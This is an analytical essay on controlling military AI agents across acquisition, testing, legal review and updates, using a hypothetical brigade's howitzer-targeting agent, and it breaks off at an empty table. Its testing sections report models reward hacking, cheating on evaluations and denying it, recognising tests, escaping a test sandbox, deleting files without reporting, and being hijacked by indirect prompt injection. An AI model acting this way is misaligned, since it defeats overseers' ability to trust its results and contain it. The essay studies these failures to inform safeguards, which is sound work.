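The government's worry about updates still stands, because Anthropic trains each new version and someone there could in theory give it a hidden flaw. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every version before use, and that its record didn't explain why those tests would miss such a flaw. ABC News reports that at a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If they are right, the same problem applies to every developer's model, including the ones replacing Claude. It would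 also weaken any claim that testing gives the Pentagon control over what a model does.

### Should a developer limit lawful military uses?

According to Lin's earlier ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use the model for purposes Claude wasn't ready for. The Pentagon replied that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

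The main argument for the developer is that it knows its own models. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from understanding how these models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning its military expertise. Attackers must forecast a weapon's effects to comply with IHL, so the phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't settle which uses are lawful. If the developer believes its model can't reliably distinguish a launcher from a delivery lorry, the lawyers reviewing the drone need to know. Anthropic's limit was also stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which bans no type of autonomous weapon.

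On the other side, voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A firm can change its policy or owners, and an armed force that uses five models might have to fight under five sets of rules. Another developer could use its power to restrict a model for worse ends, such as forbidding the model's use to defend an ally it disliked. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be certain what the technology will do for them.

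This objection is stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the one on weapons. In a democracy, legislators should decide whether surveillance law is out of date, although a company may reasonably refuse to help in the meantime. The weapons limit was closer to a manufacturer's warning. An aircraft maker can publish a maximum load without vetoing the air force's missions. But an air force can still exceed that load in an emergency and take responsibility for the result, so the comparison supports a duty to disclose a model's weaknesses better than it supports a ban in the contract.

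Anthropic's limits were a weak safeguard because they constrained the Pentagon only as long as it depended on Claude. If one company declines to supply the drone's software but another will, the people near a rocket launcher are no safer. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

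## What the five texts share, and whether it holds for a general-purpose agent

None of the five texts requires a person to decide at the moment of every attack. They differ more in what they cover, whom they bind and what happens when a weapon changes.

| Text | Scope | Legal force | Stages named | Human decision near the attack | Trigger for a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle (c), 2019 | Autonomous weapons | Political | "Various stages", none named | Not required | None |
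| Australia's system of control, 2019 | Any use of force by Australian forces | National working paper | Nine | A commander decides before launch | None fixed, but evaluation after use may lead to one |
| UK policy, 2022, and JSP 936, 2024 | Weapons that select and attack targets; JSP 936 covers most defence AI | National policy; JSP 936 binds the ministry and armed forces | Planning through to use and updates | Depends on context | "Material changes" |
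| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI of every kind | Non-binding | Development, deployment and use | Not required | None for legal review, though testing should continue |
| The Group's report, 2026 | Autonomous weapons in armed conflict | Non-binding | "Various stages", in the Chair's summary | Human judgement, possibly before launch | None |

A decision made in advance controls an attack only if it still fits the weapon and its surroundings when the attack comes. Four assumptions make that likely, and the officials who drafted the texts seem to have relied on all of them:

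- A bounded system. The weapon does a known job, so people can state its use and limit it. The Declaration calls for "explicit, well-defined uses". The Group's 2023 report had already told states to limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.
- A directing state. A government decides what happens at each stage, or gives orders to whoever does the work. All of Australia's Accountable Officers, for instance, are defence officials.
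- A stable system. Forces use the same weapon that testers tested and lawyers reviewed.
- Knowledge that reaches the commander. Engineers tell testers what they built, and testers tell lawyers and instructors how it fails. In a United Nations transcript, the Chair says that a requirement underpins the 2026 report's risk measures: people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

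All four are roughly true of the Harpy, which does one job and can be tested by its owners against the radar signals they load. They are harder to satisfy for an agent in an army headquarters. For example, a brigade fighting over farmland might want help finding enemy howitzers, so an integrator connects a general-purpose model to its patrol reports, intercepted radio messages and drone pictures. The agent merges these into a list of suspected guns, proposes which ones to attack, and assigns drones, some armed and some carrying only cameras.

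### Is the agent an autonomous weapon?

Paragraph 25 of the 2026 report, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

The paragraph doesn't apply if the agent only proposes howitzers, an officer picks one and a drone crew fires, because people then select and engage the target. It applies if the agent sends armed drones to attack whatever guns are on its list. That remains true if the order is to destroy howitzers in a certain area, because under the Chair's distinction this is a class of targets rather than a group that the attackers have picked out. The result would probably be different if an officer marked three particular guns and left the agent to choose only which drone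 attacks each one.

Many real systems will fall in between. The agent may be able to order the attack itself, while a setting makes it wait for an officer's approval. In a United Nations transcript, the Chair reads the paragraph as depending on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. On that reading, the integrator can't take the agent out of the paragraph by calling it a planning aid. The approval setting may not take it out either, since the system can still attack with the setting off. British officials feared this result when they complained about definitions based on what a weapon could do.

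But "capable" must have some limit, because a general-purpose model could do almost anything with the right connections. If the word covered whatever a system could do after an engineer added another tool, the chatbot that drafts the brigade's leave forms would be part of an autonomous weapon. It is more sensible to read "capable" as covering what users can make the combination do without rebuilding it. The agent would then fall under paragraph 25 even if it had an approval step, as long as an officer could switch that step off in a menu, but not if it had no connection to the armed drones.

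The words "operating together", which replaced the "functionally integrated combination" of the GGE on LAWS draft, cause a different problem. In his EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari reads the older wording as covering a component only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery's launcher counts because the battery can't fire without it, but a military weather station that only sends the battery useful data doesn't. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* had set a similar limit in 2015. It included sensors, targeting processes and communication links, even when they were spread over several platforms, but only those "necessary for an engagement to occur".

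By that test, the headquarters agent might not count. If each armed drone can find and strike a howitzer by itself, it doesn't need an agent to tell it where to look. Under the 2026 wording, though, the agent and the drones clearly operate together. Sari adds that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find, validate and strike a target may all change with the circumstances, so people can't always say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. His point applies especially well to an agent that chooses its tools at each step. It might rely on a patrol report and a drone one day, and on an intercepted message and a different drone the next.

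Sari also thinks that, read literally, the paragraph could cover single components merely because they can contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of assets that are neither weapons nor means of warfare, and he isn't sure the Group intended this. The literal reading seems too broad, since paragraph 25 describes a combination that can do all three things, and a database that helps with one of them is not such a combination. But the database could be part of one, and lawyers have to decide where their review stops. For the brigade, the review should cover at least the model, its instructions, its tools and the drones, because a change to any of these could change what the drones strike.

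The Declaration avoids this problem because it covers decision support as well as weapons. So if an officer approves each strike, the agent may fall outside the Group's two texts but remain within the Declaration, Australia's system and JSP 936. In what follows, the brigade lets the agent send armed drones without anyone approving each strike, so the agent clearly falls within paragraph 25.

### Acquisition and development

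The army can still define a use when it acquires the agent. It might ask for one that attacks howitzers in open country and keeps the reports it used for each decision. In an event notice on UNODA's page for the 2026 session, the Stockholm institute SIPRI describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. It also says states are adapting their procurement to adopt military AI faster. That could leave less time for these tasks just as they become harder.

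The assumption of a bounded system therefore holds at this stage, at least on paper. The assumption of a directing state holds only in part, because the army is choosing among models that already exist. Khotcholava (2026) points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before deployment. An army that orders a new missile can ask for a different seeker, but if an army buying access to a model asks for a different one, the developer may have little reason to make it.

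The agent is developed in two stages. The developer first trains the model, and the assumption that a state directs development fails at this stage. The integrator later writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and builds the list of enemy guns, all of which the army can direct through its contract. This division affects how errors can be corrected. An engineer can narrow the signal library of a radar-seeking munition that confuses two signals, but if the agent mistakes a tractor towing irrigation pipe for a howitzer, nobody can simply open the model and correct the entry for tractors. The integrator can add an instruction, supply examples or train the model further, and then has to test whether the change helped and whether it made anything else worse.

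If the contracts don't require the developer and the integrator to exchange what they know about the training and the mission, no one will be able to explain the tractor mistake fully. The commander won't find the missing information in the file, because neither firm will have put it there.

### How far tests predict an agent's behaviour

Testers can at least count mistakes. If the agent completes *n* trial missions without one, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about

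3 / *n*

Completing 300 missions without a failure would put the failure rate below roughly 1 per cent, but only if the trials are independent and are a fair sample of the real missions. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). An agent that fails once in a hundred missions may still fail nearly every time a patrol report mentions irrigation.

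A fair sample is easier to collect for the Harpy than for the agent. A radar signal has a limited number of properties, such as frequency and pulse rate, and testers can vary them one by one. Patrols write their reports in ordinary language, with slang, spelling mistakes and wrong grid references. The agent also works in many steps, so a small early misreading can affect everything after it. The ICRC valued the July 2026 draft's requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", but for an agent, variety may be harder to provide than realism.

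Another danger is that the agent passes a test without doing the task. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for results, and some agents learn shortcuts that score well without doing what the person who set the task wanted. Engineers call this reward hacking or cheating, although "cheating" here doesn't imply intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times. Some of the results below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from the tracker.

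| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are partly good news for people who want to control weapons in advance, because outsiders can measure the behaviour, the best models seldom show it, and an army could refuse to buy the worst. But an average of 0.8 per cent could mean that the agent cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and in none of the other 24. If that scenario resembled the brigade's work, the average would be far too low for the brigade. Even at that average, an agent that handled 200 tasks a day would cheat 1.6 times a day. The brigade's actual rate could be lower, because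 many tasks offer no shortcut, or higher, because the tracker measures ordinary tasks rather than targeting.

In one of Faisal's examples, an agent was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If an officer told the brigade's agent to clear a backlog of unconfirmed sightings by noon, it might do something similar and mark every sighting as confirmed, because that is the quickest way to finish.

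Cheating also makes the tests less trustworthy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task or its environment. If the army's testers keep the true gun positions in a file on the same network as the agent, a high score may show only that the agent found the file.

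*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. For the other passes, they had searched the internet for published solutions, read answer files or used similar shortcuts. Testers who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

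Investigators also cannot rely on asking the agent what it did. In AISI's tests on cyber tasks, all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An inquiry into a strike would need the agent's records, which the Group's final report no longer calls for.

Developers and outside researchers have also found that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that can tell a test from a real operation may behave better in the test, even if the testers make no mistakes. A military exercise with invented villages and unusually tidy reports could be easy to recognise. The army could replay records of real operations instead, but these would still look different if the drones never reported wind damage or flat batteries.

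It is unclear how much cheating on office chores or hacking exercises reveals about targeting. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating should worry people more where the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions some evidence for this from Anthropic research in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. But targeting software works with different tools and under different checks, so the tracker's percentages should not be converted into a rate of unlawful strikes. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that testing the brigade's agent gives useful information about the situations the testers tried, provided they read the records and not just the scores. The assumption of a bounded system holds only in part at this stage, because the testers can define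 the task but can't sample everything that may come up in it.

### Legal review and training

Lawyers can review the agent only if someone can tell them what it consists of. If the integrator fixes the model version, the instructions, the tools and the types of drone, the review can work much as it does for other weapons. The lawyers might, for example, approve attacks on howitzers in farmland but not in villages. But if the agent may find new data sources or call on other units' weapons by itself, the lawyers would be approving combinations that nobody has tested, and the assumption of a stable system would fail even before the first update.

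The lawyers may also lack information they need. They need to know how often the agent confuses guns with farm machinery and what tends to cause it, though they don't need every line of training data. The army's own testers can measure how often the error occurs, but they may need the developer's help to find the causes, so the lawyers may get only part of the information.

Instructors face a similar problem. They can teach a crew that a recogniser does badly with guns under camouflage nets, because that weakness will probably be the same tomorrow. An agent's weaknesses are harder to summarise. It may handle a report correctly and then get the same report wrong when another patrol words it differently. It can also write a fluent explanation for any proposal, even a bad one, which may make officers trust it too much. The ICRC listed such excessive trust, known as automation bias, among the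 reasons why supervision is not a complete solution. It also listed operators' poor awareness of the situation and the "moral buffer", the sense that the machine is responsible rather than the operator.

Training can still help a good deal. Crews could practise with exercises in which the agent confidently gives wrong answers, until they check its sources by habit. But this teaches them to catch individual mistakes, and they may have no chance to do that when the agent sends armed drones without approval.

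### Mission parameters

People can write an agent's mission parameters into its instructions or build them into the software around it, and this choice matters more than almost anything else in the case.

A commander could easily give the agent written instructions to attack only howitzers, only inside a rectangle of farmland ten kilometres by six, and no more than three times. Kouremetis's audit suggests that such instructions would reduce violations overall but not prevent them. When the researchers told the models not to cheat, listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share that cheated fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still produced passes by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more often when given instructions. Some of the cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

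The program that controls the drones could reject any coordinates outside the rectangle, block a fourth attack and ground the drones after two hours, whatever the model outputs. Engineers can test such rules almost completely, because the rules involve only numbers. The agent can therefore be as bounded as the Harpy in place, time and number of attacks.

The type of target is different because no simple rule can check that an object is a howitzer. Recognising howitzers is part of the job the army bought the agent to do. The agent could also widen the category without changing any setting. For example, it might learn from an intercepted message that a barn holds the guns' ammunition, and list the barn as part of the artillery. A commander would still see the same rectangle, hours and word "artillery" on the screen.

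According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the Group's draft on 3 September because he found the older word ambiguous. Neither word makes clear whether the agent has changed its mission parameters or applied them. The better answer is that it has changed them, because the commander made a judgement about guns standing in fields, not buildings. But software that checks only for changed settings would not detect this change.

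### Use and updates

During an operation, the agent reads material that the enemy can influence, such as radio messages or the contents of a captured phone. Someone could plant a sentence there that the model treats as an instruction rather than as evidence. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and "no model came out clean".

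An enemy could lure a Harpy with a decoy transmitter beside a clinic, but the decoy has to imitate the one kind of signal the munition detects. Hidden text might affect any decision a general-purpose agent makes, including which reports it ignores. Separating the part of the system that reads enemy messages from the part that assigns armed drones can limit the damage. Without that separation, the assumption that the state directs this stage is only partly true.

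Agents can also get around the limits of the systems they run in. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Neither case involved weapons, and an isolated military network would remove many of the opportunities for such behaviour. Still, both cases show that an integrator should test the barriers meant to contain an agent as well as the agent's accuracy.

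The assumption of a stable system fails most clearly when a model is updated. If the brigade uses a model on the developer's servers, the model may change between the legal review and the attack, and no army could complete a full legal review every few days. Gray Swan dates its reports on three Gemini 4 models 10, 12 and 18 November. Of the last two, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and Neon in 8.0 per cent. These are separate models, not successive updates of one, but the gap shows that a test of one model reveals little about another with nearly the same name.

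Besides changes to the model, the integrator may rewrite an instruction after a complaint, or an intelligence officer may add a new kind of gun to the database. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) calls for continuous legal review of "materially modified" systems. For the agent, that can't mean a new legal review after every edit, but testers could repeat their trials after each change and send the agent back to the lawyers if its errors rose above the level on which the lawyers had based their approval.

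### Freezing the agent

A defender of the life-cycle approach can reply that most of these difficulties come from careless purchasing. The army could obtain one version of the model, run it on its own machines and forbid any change without a new review. The integrator could restrict the agent to a few tools and set firm limits on the place, time and number of attacks. The lawyers would then review the whole system, including the drones, for the single task of attacking howitzers in open farmland.

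This is a good reply, because forces would use the same file that testers had examined, so the assumption of a stable system would hold. The demand is also realistic, since Claude Gov already worked much like this, with an approved version that stayed in place until someone replaced it. Restricting the task and the tools would do much to bound the system. Even the ICRC, which is wary of autonomous weapons, accepts that constraints on task, environment, duration and area can make the consequences of using one more predictable.

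The lack of control over the developer also matters less under this arrangement. Armies have long put civilian engines, radios and computer chips in their weapons without directing their design, and they test the finished product. Reviewers need to know how often the agent attacks the wrong thing in the conditions where the brigade will use it. The army can find that out in its own trials, without access to the training data. If it can't, the lawyers conducting the legal review should reject the agent.

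Armies arguably already rely on general-purpose agents, in the ordinary sense of the word, because they rely on soldiers. No government directed a soldier's upbringing, and he may misunderstand an order and sometimes lies about having followed it. Commanders still control soldiers through training, orders and supervision, and no one expects them to have a full account of a soldier's education before sending him on patrol.

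The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial. Different soldiers also make different mistakes, whereas every headquarters that runs the frozen version has the same model with the same weaknesses. If the model misidentifies irrigation pipe as a gun barrel, it may do so in forty brigades on the same morning. The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engine has a fairly small set of operating conditions, such as temperature and load, while the agent has to interpret whatever people write.

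Freezing the agent's version keeps its behaviour stable, but it can still respond badly to a report that no tester thought of. Restricting its tools limits the actions it can take, but it can still make mistakes with the tools it has. If one of them is an armed drone, a mistake about a tractor can kill the driver.

The integrator could address that too by adding a separate, narrow image recogniser that has to confirm a howitzer before any drone fires. Testers know how to measure how accurate such a recogniser is, and text hidden in a radio message can't change its output. It would sometimes miss real howitzers, so the army would lose some chances for lawful attacks. But the most important safeguard at the moment of attack would then be a conventional component, and the four assumptions would hold for it much as they do for the Harpy. The general-purpose model would do the searching and sorting,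 where a mistake is more likely to waste a flight than to kill someone.

An army that freezes a version for two years also keeps its security flaws, and an enemy who obtains a similar commercial model can practise against it. Replacing the version quickly fixes the flaws but makes the test results out of date. A reasonable compromise would be to run the new version, without access to weapons, alongside the old one, compare what the two propose for several weeks, and switch only after testers and lawyers have looked at the differences.

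Keeping the agent to one task may be harder. The brigade paid for a general-purpose model partly because it can do many things, and after a few successful weeks an officer will want it to look for supply trucks as well. That change may take one sentence in the instructions. It would need new trials and a new review, since supply trucks look much more like civilian vehicles than howitzers do, but unless the integrator had locked the instructions, the software would not prevent anyone from making the change without them.

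WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, quotes Anthropic's Amodei as saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This may be too strong as a claim about every possible weapon. A frozen agent that sends drones against howitzers in empty fields, with a separate recogniser and firm limits, could plausibly pass an honest review. An agent with authority to strike whatever it considers useful across a populated district should not pass, because its testers can't sample enough of what it will meet and its commander can't predict what it will attack. In cases between these two, a person who checks each target shortly before the strike can partly make up for weaknesses in the earlier stages, if that person has enough time and sees the original pictures rather than only the agent's summary.

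None of the five texts requires an army to freeze a model. British policy comes closest by requiring tests after updates, and the Declaration's clause on well-defined uses supports limiting an agent to one task. An army that wants to do more can impose most of the restrictions itself, but it can't freeze a version it isn't allowed to keep. If the developer offers the model only on its own servers and retires old versions when it likes, the version the brigade's lawyers approve may be retired before the drones take off.

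## Which duties reach the firms that build the models

Suppose the brigade's agent runs on the developer's servers, and the developer replaces the model three weeks after the army's lawyers approved the agent. The new version reads patrol reports better but mistakes irrigation pipe for a gun barrel three times as often. The lawyers would want to know this before the next drone takes off. The five texts address governments, so they give the developer almost no duty to tell the lawyers.

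In a study published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies on 9 November 2026, Horan and colleagues examine what the Group's report, the most recent text, means for defence manufacturers. They find that it places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities.

This follows largely from the law the Group relied on. IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and a software company is normally none of these. A court could convict an engineer who knowingly helped commit a war crime, but an engineer who releases a routine update knows nothing about any attack. A government could write stricter duties for companies into its own law, but that would do little for an army that buys its models from abroad.

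### Three proposals from The Hague

Horan and colleagues want lawyers to review a system again whenever someone materially modifies it. They also call for stricter technical standards and a formal way for companies and outside experts to contribute to future international rules.

The first proposal would restore something like the clause on modified weapons that the Group dropped. But lawyers can't review a change they haven't heard about, and the word "materially" makes it harder to decide which changes to report. The developer may not know that anyone uses the model to find howitzers, so it can't judge whether an update is material to that use. It would therefore have to announce every change and let the army decide which ones are material.

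Technical standards could reach companies more directly, because a buyer can write a standard into a contract and an auditor can check compliance. A useful standard might require developers to give each version a permanent identifier and publish results for the old and new versions on the same tests. Neither requirement would reveal how the model works. General tests would probably miss the irrigation pipe, so the army would still need its own tests.

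Involving industry could give diplomats information they need, such as how often developers replace a model and how long they can keep an old one running. But developers also have an interest in keeping their own duties light, so it would be sensible to include independent experts too. The Group's talks until 2028 would be an obvious place to try this.

Heavier duties for companies also carry a risk. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that governments may come to trust their suppliers, including developers of general-purpose models, to deliver AI that is "lawful by design". They found that references to IHL were largely absent from company websites and recruitment pages, including those of Anduril, Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Anthropic, but such pages are weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know. Their stronger argument is that whether an attack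 is lawful depends on how and where forces use the system, which no designer can settle in advance.

The developer should therefore supply facts about the model that the state's lawyers can't easily find out for themselves, rather than be made to certify that the agent complies with IHL. Bruun and Goussac mention decision thresholds, the points at which software counts something as a target. Suppose the integrator told the agent to list any object that the model rates at least 80 per cent likely to be a howitzer. If the new version of the model rates all objects higher, more tractors will pass the threshold, although nobody on the army's side has changed it.

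### What a contract can require

A contract can oblige a developer to supply such facts. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), divides a typical military purchase into six phases, from assessing what the forces need to reviewing what they received. Specifying requirements and contracting matter most for life-cycle control. The army should make its requirements "explicit, testable and contractable", because adding them later may be difficult. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which risks and failures. It can also require the supplier to share documents for the legal review, and provide for repeated assessment as the system changes.

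With details invented for the brigade, the terms might be:

- Test data. The developer hands over its test results, including the weaknesses it found, and lets the army run its own trials.
- Notice of updates. The developer announces each change thirty days ahead and says which abilities got worse. The old version stays available until the army accepts the new one.
- Access for reviewers. Testers and lawyers may question the engineers and read internal documents under a confidentiality agreement.
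- Logs. The integrator records every input, output and use of a tool, along with the model version, and keeps the records long enough for an inquiry.

Such terms could also avoid a dispute about Article 36. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol doesn't define a "new" weapon, so it is unclear when software that changes repeatedly becomes new. A ministry doesn't have to settle this question if it assesses every new version and buys only from suppliers that identify their versions.

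The Pentagon planned something similar in 2022, when it called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies if forces can't use a system in line with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the Pentagon can apply its guidance while also trying to buy much faster.

### What a mass-market buyer can obtain

An army that subscribes to a commercial model like any other business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. These vary, but the difference from a product built to order is roughly this:

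| Term | Product built to order | Mass-market model |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Results on the army's own task | Published results on general tests, plus whatever the army measures itself |
| Notice of updates | An agreed period and a right to refuse | Often a public announcement and a retirement date, though small changes may go unannounced |
| Access for reviewers | Engineers, documents and sometimes training data | Public documentation and customer support |
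| Logs | Whatever the contract specifies | The integrator's own record of inputs, outputs and tools, but nothing from inside the developer's servers |

Logs are the easiest of these to obtain, because the integrator writes the software that connects the model to its tools and can record what passes between them. Notice is harder to obtain because the developer has to cooperate.

A large customer can negotiate better terms. The Pentagon got its own fixed version of Claude, though even it couldn't persuade Anthropic to drop the last two usage limits. A small army has far less to offer a developer with millions of civilian customers. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello warns that governments may become dependent on their suppliers when they buy military AI, and sets out five governance questions to ask before signing. That is the right time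 to ask because an army has little leverage left once it has built its headquarters around one model.

An army that downloads a model avoids unannounced changes, but it may have no contract with the developer, in which case no one is obliged to warn it if the developer later finds a serious flaw.

The army may have a contract only with the integrator, which rents the model from a cloud company, which has its own contract with the developer. The integrator can't promise the army thirty days' notice if the cloud company promises the integrator only seven. Each contract in the chain therefore has to contain the same duty, and the army should ask to see that it does.

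If the developer won't promise notice of changes to the model, the integrator can test for them itself. Suppose it keeps 500 old patrol reports for which testers know the right answers, and runs them through the agent each morning. If the error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, mistakes should rise from about five to about fifteen, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But if the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the expected number of mistakes rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, and one morning's results would be almost useless for detecting the change. Such checks catch large changes in common tasks but miss rare errors that could still kill someone.

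### Buying faster

Governments are changing how they buy AI, which makes these terms both more necessary and harder to enforce. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier sells continuous updates along with the product, usually through the cloud. Traditional procurement is designed for a finished product that testers can certify before delivery. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months.

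Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most three years for digital programmes. By default, it has the ministry field a minimum version quickly and improve it in service. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the procurement model doesn't explain how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI enter into the process. JSP 936 requires tests after updates, but a project team under a deadline would have to find time for them. The ministry's AI Model Arena, a pilot that began in November 2025, is a common platform for evaluating models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It might help, since testers could use it again after each update.

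Ukraine has gone further by letting military units buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. According to Goussac and Boulanin, products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, though few details are public. Direct buying may be the right choice for a country under invasion, since an advantage in drone software can disappear within months. But a unit at the front is poorly placed to act on a notice that a model has changed. It would make more sense for suppliers to notify Brave1, which could warn every unit that bought the product.

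Goussac and Boulanin don't think speed and responsibility necessarily conflict. Closer contact with suppliers, for example, could make a ministry explain why it needs an AI system at all. But they also see a danger that suppliers will use this contact to shape what the military asks for. Their main safeguard is for states to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, with their own experts or trusted third parties.

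Even a good contract gives only limited control. If the developer breaks its promise to give notice, the army can terminate the agreement or claim damages, but probably only after the drone has hit a tractor. The driver's family isn't a party to the contract. A government that doesn't care about the error rate can leave the terms out.

### UNIDIR's voluntary framework

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies' conduct that would apply whoever their customers are. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the two organisations "launched" the framework at that year's REAIM summit, meaning that they started the work of writing it. Khotcholava argues that states need such a shared framework because companies make so many of the design choices.

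The contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others chose to stay anonymous. Contributing doesn't commit a company to anything, or even imply that it endorses the result. This probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also lets a company help write a rule on updates and then ignore it.

UNIDIR lists system design, data practices, testing, and maintenance and support after deployment as the areas where companies' decisions affect the risk of harm. Updates belong under maintenance, but its description doesn't mention general-purpose models. A company that maintains a targeting system knows who its military customers are, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an integrator has built the model into such a system, in which case a guideline to "inform the military customer" would not reach the developer.

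The framework will also draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should identify and reduce the harm they contribute to. In the brigade's case, this might mean the developer asks integrators whether they use its model in weapons and notifies those that do. That would be an improvement, but for now no company has to do it. A ministry could make it binding by writing the finished guidelines into its contracts.

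### The EU AI Act and the military exclusion

Unlike UNIDIR's guidelines, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and it imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested a model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and keep this information up to date. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

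However, under Article 2(3) the Act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A civilian model that a developer also sells to an army stays under the Act, because its use isn't exclusively military. The brigade's agent has only a military use, so it falls outside the Act, even though the Act still covers the model inside it.

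After the update, the developer would have to correct its documentation for companies that build civilian products in the EU. An integrator that also makes civilian products could read the same documentation. One that works only for the army might not be able to demand it, since the Act doesn't cover its product. The documentation would describe the model's general abilities and wouldn't mention howitzers.

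A version that the developer trains only for armed forces is a harder case. The exclusion covers AI "systems" and doesn't mention models, so a lawyer could argue that the duties on models still apply. The exclusion's purpose suggests that they don't. If so, a developer has fewer duties under the Act the more closely it adapts its model to war.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly by saying that public international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force. That is a fair reason for not applying consumer-style safety rules to missiles. But international law puts most of its duties on states, so the developer of a military model can end up covered by neither. Participants in the Geneva talks have noticed the issue. UNODA lists an event during the Group's last session at which the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and a German foundation compared the Act with South Korea's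 AI law, with "security exceptions" as one of the themes.

### Secrecy on both sides

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of the information an army's reviewers might want. Competitors could copy a training method, and a detailed account of what a model refuses to do could help people get around its refusals. Goussac and Boulanin accept that commercial sensitivities limit how much buyers can learn about an algorithm. Some governments take the companies' side. Turkey, for example, put on record that the Group's report doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data.

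Armies also have secrets. If the brigade told the developer which guns it was looking for, where, and what kinds of report it was using, a leak could help the enemy hide the guns. But the developer can't test an update on a task that nobody has described to it.

These objections justify withholding source code and battle plans, but not the fact that a model has changed. A notice needs only a version identifier, a date and a warning about abilities that got worse. The army can run its own tests to find out what the change means for howitzers, or give its reports and pictures to an evaluator with a security clearance. The evaluator could test the new version before its release and tell the developer only whether it passed. The evaluator would hold secrets from both sides, which would make it an attractive target for spies, so this work suits a few well-protected organisations better than a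 large market.

For the brigade, information about the update would have to travel like this:

| Who tells | Whom | What | What requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
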